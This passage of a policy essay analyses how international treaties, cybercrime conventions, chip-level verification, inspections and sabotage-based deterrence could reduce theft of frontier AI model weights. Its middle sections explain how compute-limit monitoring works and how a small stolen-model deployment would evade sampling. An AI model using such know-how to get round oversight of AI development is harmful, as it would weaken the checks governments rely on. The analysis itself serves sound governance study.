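A government can also distance itself from the hackers who steal for it. FireEye described China's hackers as a mixture of officials, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and doubted that the state directed them all to the same degree. CNAS suggested that the word "knowingly" in the 2015 promise may have encouraged more deniable operations.

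For these reasons, a punishment would have to be very large to deter theft. Suppose a stolen model is worth $6 billion to a state and there is a 10% chance that anyone proves the theft. The penalty would have to exceed $60 billion to make stealing a bad bet. Broad trade sanctions could cost the state that much, but they would also hurt the country that imposed them.

A better-drafted treaty could close some of the gaps by forbidding countries to take or use each other's unpublished weights, whatever the purpose and whether the thief used a network or a bribed engineer. Investigators would no longer need to prove a motive. However, the United States would have to give up a kind of spying it has always defended, even against Chinese models it considers dangerous.

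### Criminals and the states that shelter them

Treaties against cybercrime are further along. The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, has about 80 members, including the United States and most of Europe. Members must make it a crime to break into a computer, intercept private data or sell tools for doing so. They must also be able to quickly order a company to preserve electronic evidence, and they keep a 24-hour contact point for urgent requests. If a gang copied a lab's weights to rented servers in another member state, police there could order the hosting company to preserve the records before the gang deleted them.

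The convention covers theft by insiders less well. Its central offence is access "without right", and an engineer may not commit it by copying weights they are allowed to open for work. In 2021 the US Supreme Court interpreted America's main hacking law similarly narrowly. Prosecutors would then need trade-secret law, as in Ding's case, although member countries can still use the convention to share electronic evidence of other crimes.

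Neither China nor Russia has joined the Budapest Convention. Both signed the newer UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 and which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign at the ceremony. The UN convention covers much the same kinds of break-in as the Budapest Convention and sets its own rules for extradition and sharing evidence. It takes effect once 40 countries have ratified it. Human rights groups object that governments could use its powers against critics, and security researchers fear prosecution for the kind of testing that exposed the flaws at OpenAI and Anthropic.

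Neither convention can make an unwilling government hand over a suspect. Both let a country refuse help that would harm its sovereignty or security, and Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its own citizens. A country that refuses on grounds of nationality is supposed to consider prosecuting the suspect itself, but it decides how hard to pursue the case. Cooperation also depends on politics. In January 2022 Russia arrested alleged members of the REvil ransomware gang at the US government's request, but its invasion of Ukraine weeks later ended most such help.

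A criminal group in a safe country would therefore have little to fear while its members stayed there. If wider membership and faster cooperation cut the yearly risk of theft by criminals from 5% to 4%, the combined risk from criminals and states would fall only from about 19% to about 18%.

### Why a limit on AI needs guarded weights

Governments might also want a treaty for reasons unrelated to theft. If they feared losing control of very powerful AI, they could agree not to train models above a certain size, or not to use models to automate AI research until they understood the risks. Theft would then matter because stealing a model would be a cheap way to get around these limits.

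A treaty might limit training runs to 10^26 operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, reaching that limit takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But a state that stole a two-terabyte model trained before the limit took effect could run it on about 16 chips. Every country that keeps such a model would therefore have to guard it, because others could steal one from whichever lab was least secure.

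A limit could also make stolen weights more valuable, because open-weight developers would stop catching up under a freeze. If a lab had an unreleased model seven months ahead of the best open one when the freeze began, a thief who stole its weights could keep that lead for as long as the freeze lasted.

Leaked insights would also weaken a limit on computing power. Historically, the computing needed for a given result has halved every eight months. At that rate, a training run within the limit could, after two years, match one that would have needed eight times as much computing at the start. The limit would have to fall over time, or also cover research into more efficient training.

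### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could find large data centres from satellite images, electricity contracts and the heat they give off. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could also compare factory records with the chips they find. To learn what the chips are doing, they would need something like Yonadav Shavit's scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In this scheme, each chip occasionally records a hash of the weights it is working on. The hash is a short code computed from the weights, which changes if they change but does not reveal them. The developer keeps a full record of its training runs. Inspectors sample some chips, and the developer has to show that the hashes on those chips match the declared runs. Inspectors can then repeat small parts of a run to check that the record is genuine.

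Sampling works well against large violations. If a country had a million declared chips and used 29,000 of them for a forbidden run, a random sample of 150 chips would include at least one of the 29,000 about 99% of the time. The same sample would include at least one of 16 chips running a stolen model only about 0.2% of the time. Sampling would miss either violation if the country kept the chips at a secret site, so inspectors would also have to account for missing and smuggled chips.

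Inspections give spies a way in. Inspectors learn where the machines are, how the network is laid out and which employees have access, and any device they install could send data out. In 1999, news reports revealed that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A lab that met the draft SL5 standard would have to treat a foreign inspector as a likely OC5 attacker.

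Good design can reduce the danger. If 100,000 chips each sent out one 32-byte hash an hour, the total would be about 2.3 gigabytes a month, well within RAND's SL5 cap of 50 gigabytes. Repeating part of a training run is riskier because it needs the weights themselves. To limit that risk, both sides could build a checking computer together, keep it inside the enclave and let it report only a pass or a fail. Each side would still have to trust that the other had not hidden something in the chips, and nobody has shown that such a device would withstand an attack by a top intelligence service.

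### Proposals and talks in 2026

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and restrict research that could make the limit useless. Countries would have to register and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Those 16 chips have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so a thief running a full two-terabyte model on H100s would need a cluster large enough to fall under the rule, though a compressed copy might fit on fewer chips.

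*A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, also proposes international limits, along with a single multinational lab for frontier research. One lab would be easier to guard than several, but its staff would come from countries with reasons to spy on one another.

People inside the labs have asked for something less specific. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, which it says the world now lacks. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that in September the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. Their endorsements, which responded to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, do not commit them to any inspection.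 White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reports that policymakers had mixed reactions to the essay.

The US and Chinese governments have been talking, on and off, since 2023. According to Fudan University, they held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. In May 2026 they agreed to hold a new dialogue. In July, Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda for Xi's September visit to Washington. The AI commitments from the visit were a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

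Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that would work. The same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

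The incident channel is the part most relevant to theft. If criminals stole a dangerous model, the victim's government could use the channel to warn the other government before an attack, but it would have little reason to do so if it suspected that government of the theft. Public statements also don't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

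The United States and China have some common ground on AI risk. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos as a sign of growing cyber risk to China. The next day China's internet regulator published guidance that lists "loss of control" as a core risk. But Chen's concern about Mythos could also be a reason to steal it, and American prosecutors have repeatedly accused his ministry of stealing trade secrets.

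### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argues that a race could be held back without any treaty. A country that got far ahead in AI might dominate its rivals or lose control of its own system, and the rivals could accept neither. They could stop it by corrupting its training runs, attacking its power supply or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. Since every country knows this, none should try to race ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argue that countries are already in this position. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

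Critics doubt that the analogy holds. In a RAND commentary from March 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned whether states could tell when a rival had gone too far. AI improves gradually and mostly out of sight, unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. A government might strike too early, over a project that posed no danger, or too late. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that sabotage might not delay a determined country for long. Bombing a data centre could also start the war the threat was meant to prevent. A supporter can answer that even a modest chance of losing a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars should make a government cautious.

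The arrangement is mostly bad for preventing theft. Each side has to spy on the other's labs to know when to act, and a spy who can watch or corrupt a training run may also be able to copy the weights. A lab secured to SL5 would be hard to sabotage quietly, so the options left to its rivals would be more violent. Destroying the lab's data centre also wouldn't affect a copy that another state had already stolen and was running on a few servers elsewhere.

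### When a treaty would lower the chance of theft

A promise not to steal could help if the other side feared a specific penalty, as China apparently did in 2015, and if the promise covered theft for any purpose and by any method. Victims would also need records good enough to detect a violation. Suppose China accounts for two-thirds of the 15% yearly risk of theft by states, and such a promise halved China's share. The yearly risk would fall to about 10%, and the chance of at least one theft by a state in three years would fall from about 39% to 27%. That would be a large benefit from a document that is easy to sign. The benefit would disappear if labs relaxed their security in response, or if more skilled hackers took over the spying.

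A limit on training would lower the risk of theft if it required every country to protect its existing models to something like SL5 before the limit took effect, and required inspectors to work through devices that could not carry model weights out. Labs would have fewer new models to guard, and a slower pace would hurt them less because their competitors would be slowing down too. Without those requirements, a limit could make theft more likely, because a stolen model would keep its lead for longer and foreign inspectors would have a reason to be inside the labs.

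Neither kind of treaty would do much about an activist, a disloyal engineer or a gang in a country that refuses to cooperate. Neither would help soon, because chips that let others verify what they are computing would take years to develop, and the two governments that matter most have so far agreed only on a dialogue and a communication channel that may not yet be staffed.
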